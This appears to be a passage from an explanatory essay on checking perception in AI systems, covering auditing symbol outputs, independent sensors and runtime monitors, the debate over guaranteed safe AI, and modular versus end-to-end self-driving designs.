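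Auditors can also change one thing at a time. To test what `has_key` responds to in the toy room with the locked door, they can replace the key in the agent's hand with a metal spoon and check that `has_key` becomes false and nothing else changes. They can also leave the picture alone, change `has_key` by hand and see whether the system's plan changes. If it doesn't, the planner may be getting its information through a side channel. A system can pass either of these tests and fail the other.

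Readings from independent sensors, like the scale under the diamond's pedestal, can contradict the output of *E*. The sensors have to be physically independent, because two networks that read the same camera will both mistake a photograph of the diamond for the real one.

Some checks can continue after release. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which track minor violations that may precede serious ones. If a car should stay at least a metre away from pedestrians, frequent violations by one car may mean its sensors are dirty, while frequent violations across the fleet may mean the design is wrong. The car needs some way to measure this distance independently of *E*, since otherwise violations involving pedestrians that *E* never detects would go unrecorded.

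### The dispute over guarantees

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". Other critics object that a guarantee about a model is not a guarantee about the world, and that nobody can write a sound model of something like human psychology. They also complain that advocates refer to powerful, general AI when arguing that the approach is important, but use examples from narrow, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible. Some of them would find a convincing demonstration more persuasive than any further argument.

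Defenders reply that a model can be incomplete and still sound. It doesn't have to predict exactly what a pedestrian will do if it allows for everything the pedestrian could do, and a plan that is safe in all those cases is safe in reality. They would also monitor the system while it runs, switch to a cautious backup when observations contradict the model, and give guarantees for short periods only. Critics object that a real guarantee should make monitoring unnecessary. Defenders answer that the guarantee depends on assumptions, which the monitor checks. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

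That reply works better for *f* than for *E*. A reader can find the assumption that pedestrians walk no faster than some limit and make it more cautious. The assumption that `pedestrian` is true whenever somebody is there is just as easy to write down, but nobody can check it by inspecting a neural network. Allowing for every possible perception error is sound but often leaves no acceptable action, because the road could always contain somebody *E* has missed. Monitoring doesn't solve this either if the monitor gets its observations from *E*.

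ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the proposal appeared, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop this approach. The choice of applications strongly affects how hard the perception problem is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that need no complex specification, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. They also list code translation, where the perception problem hardly arises because the program's inputs are already symbols, and household robots, where all the questions about `Ped` apply again.

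### A separate module or one large network

Supporters of a separate perception module can cite all the methods above, because contracts, oracle comparisons, symbol-by-symbol tests and guards that check actions against a state all need an interface with named contents. After an accident, investigators can compare the recorded symbols with what was there, as they did in Tempe and San Francisco. A single network that turns camera images into steering gives them no symbols to compare, unless researchers can interpret its internal features.

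The case for one large network is that safety depends on what the whole system does. One network avoids the information loss of a fixed vocabulary, and its developers don't spend effort on perception errors that don't affect driving. It can also pass the same statistical test as a modular system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million miles without an intervention suggests a failure rate below about one in a million miles in the same conditions, and this holds however the car's software is designed. The test doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, because a collision is much easier to recognise than a correct state estimate.

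The disagreement is partly about which failures matter most. For frequent, moderately serious failures, developers can collect enough miles to see which design has fewer accidents. For failures so rare or so serious that developers can't wait to collect enough data, a separate module has an advantage, but only if its interface lets engineers do something that testing the whole system can't. A proof that the car is safe for any distance error up to 2 metres meets that condition, but a proof that assumes a correct `pedestrian` symbol doesn't, because engineers would still have to measure the same rare errors in the same way.

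Designers can also combine a large network that drives with a conventional guard that has its own radar and can stop the car. This arrangement requires neither a readable network nor a complete list of symbols. The guard can use a much smaller vocabulary than the driving network needs, perhaps only "something is there" and "it is this far away". Engineers have the best chance of specifying and testing perception when the symbols are this simple, but a guard with only these two symbols cannot tell a child from a cardboard box.
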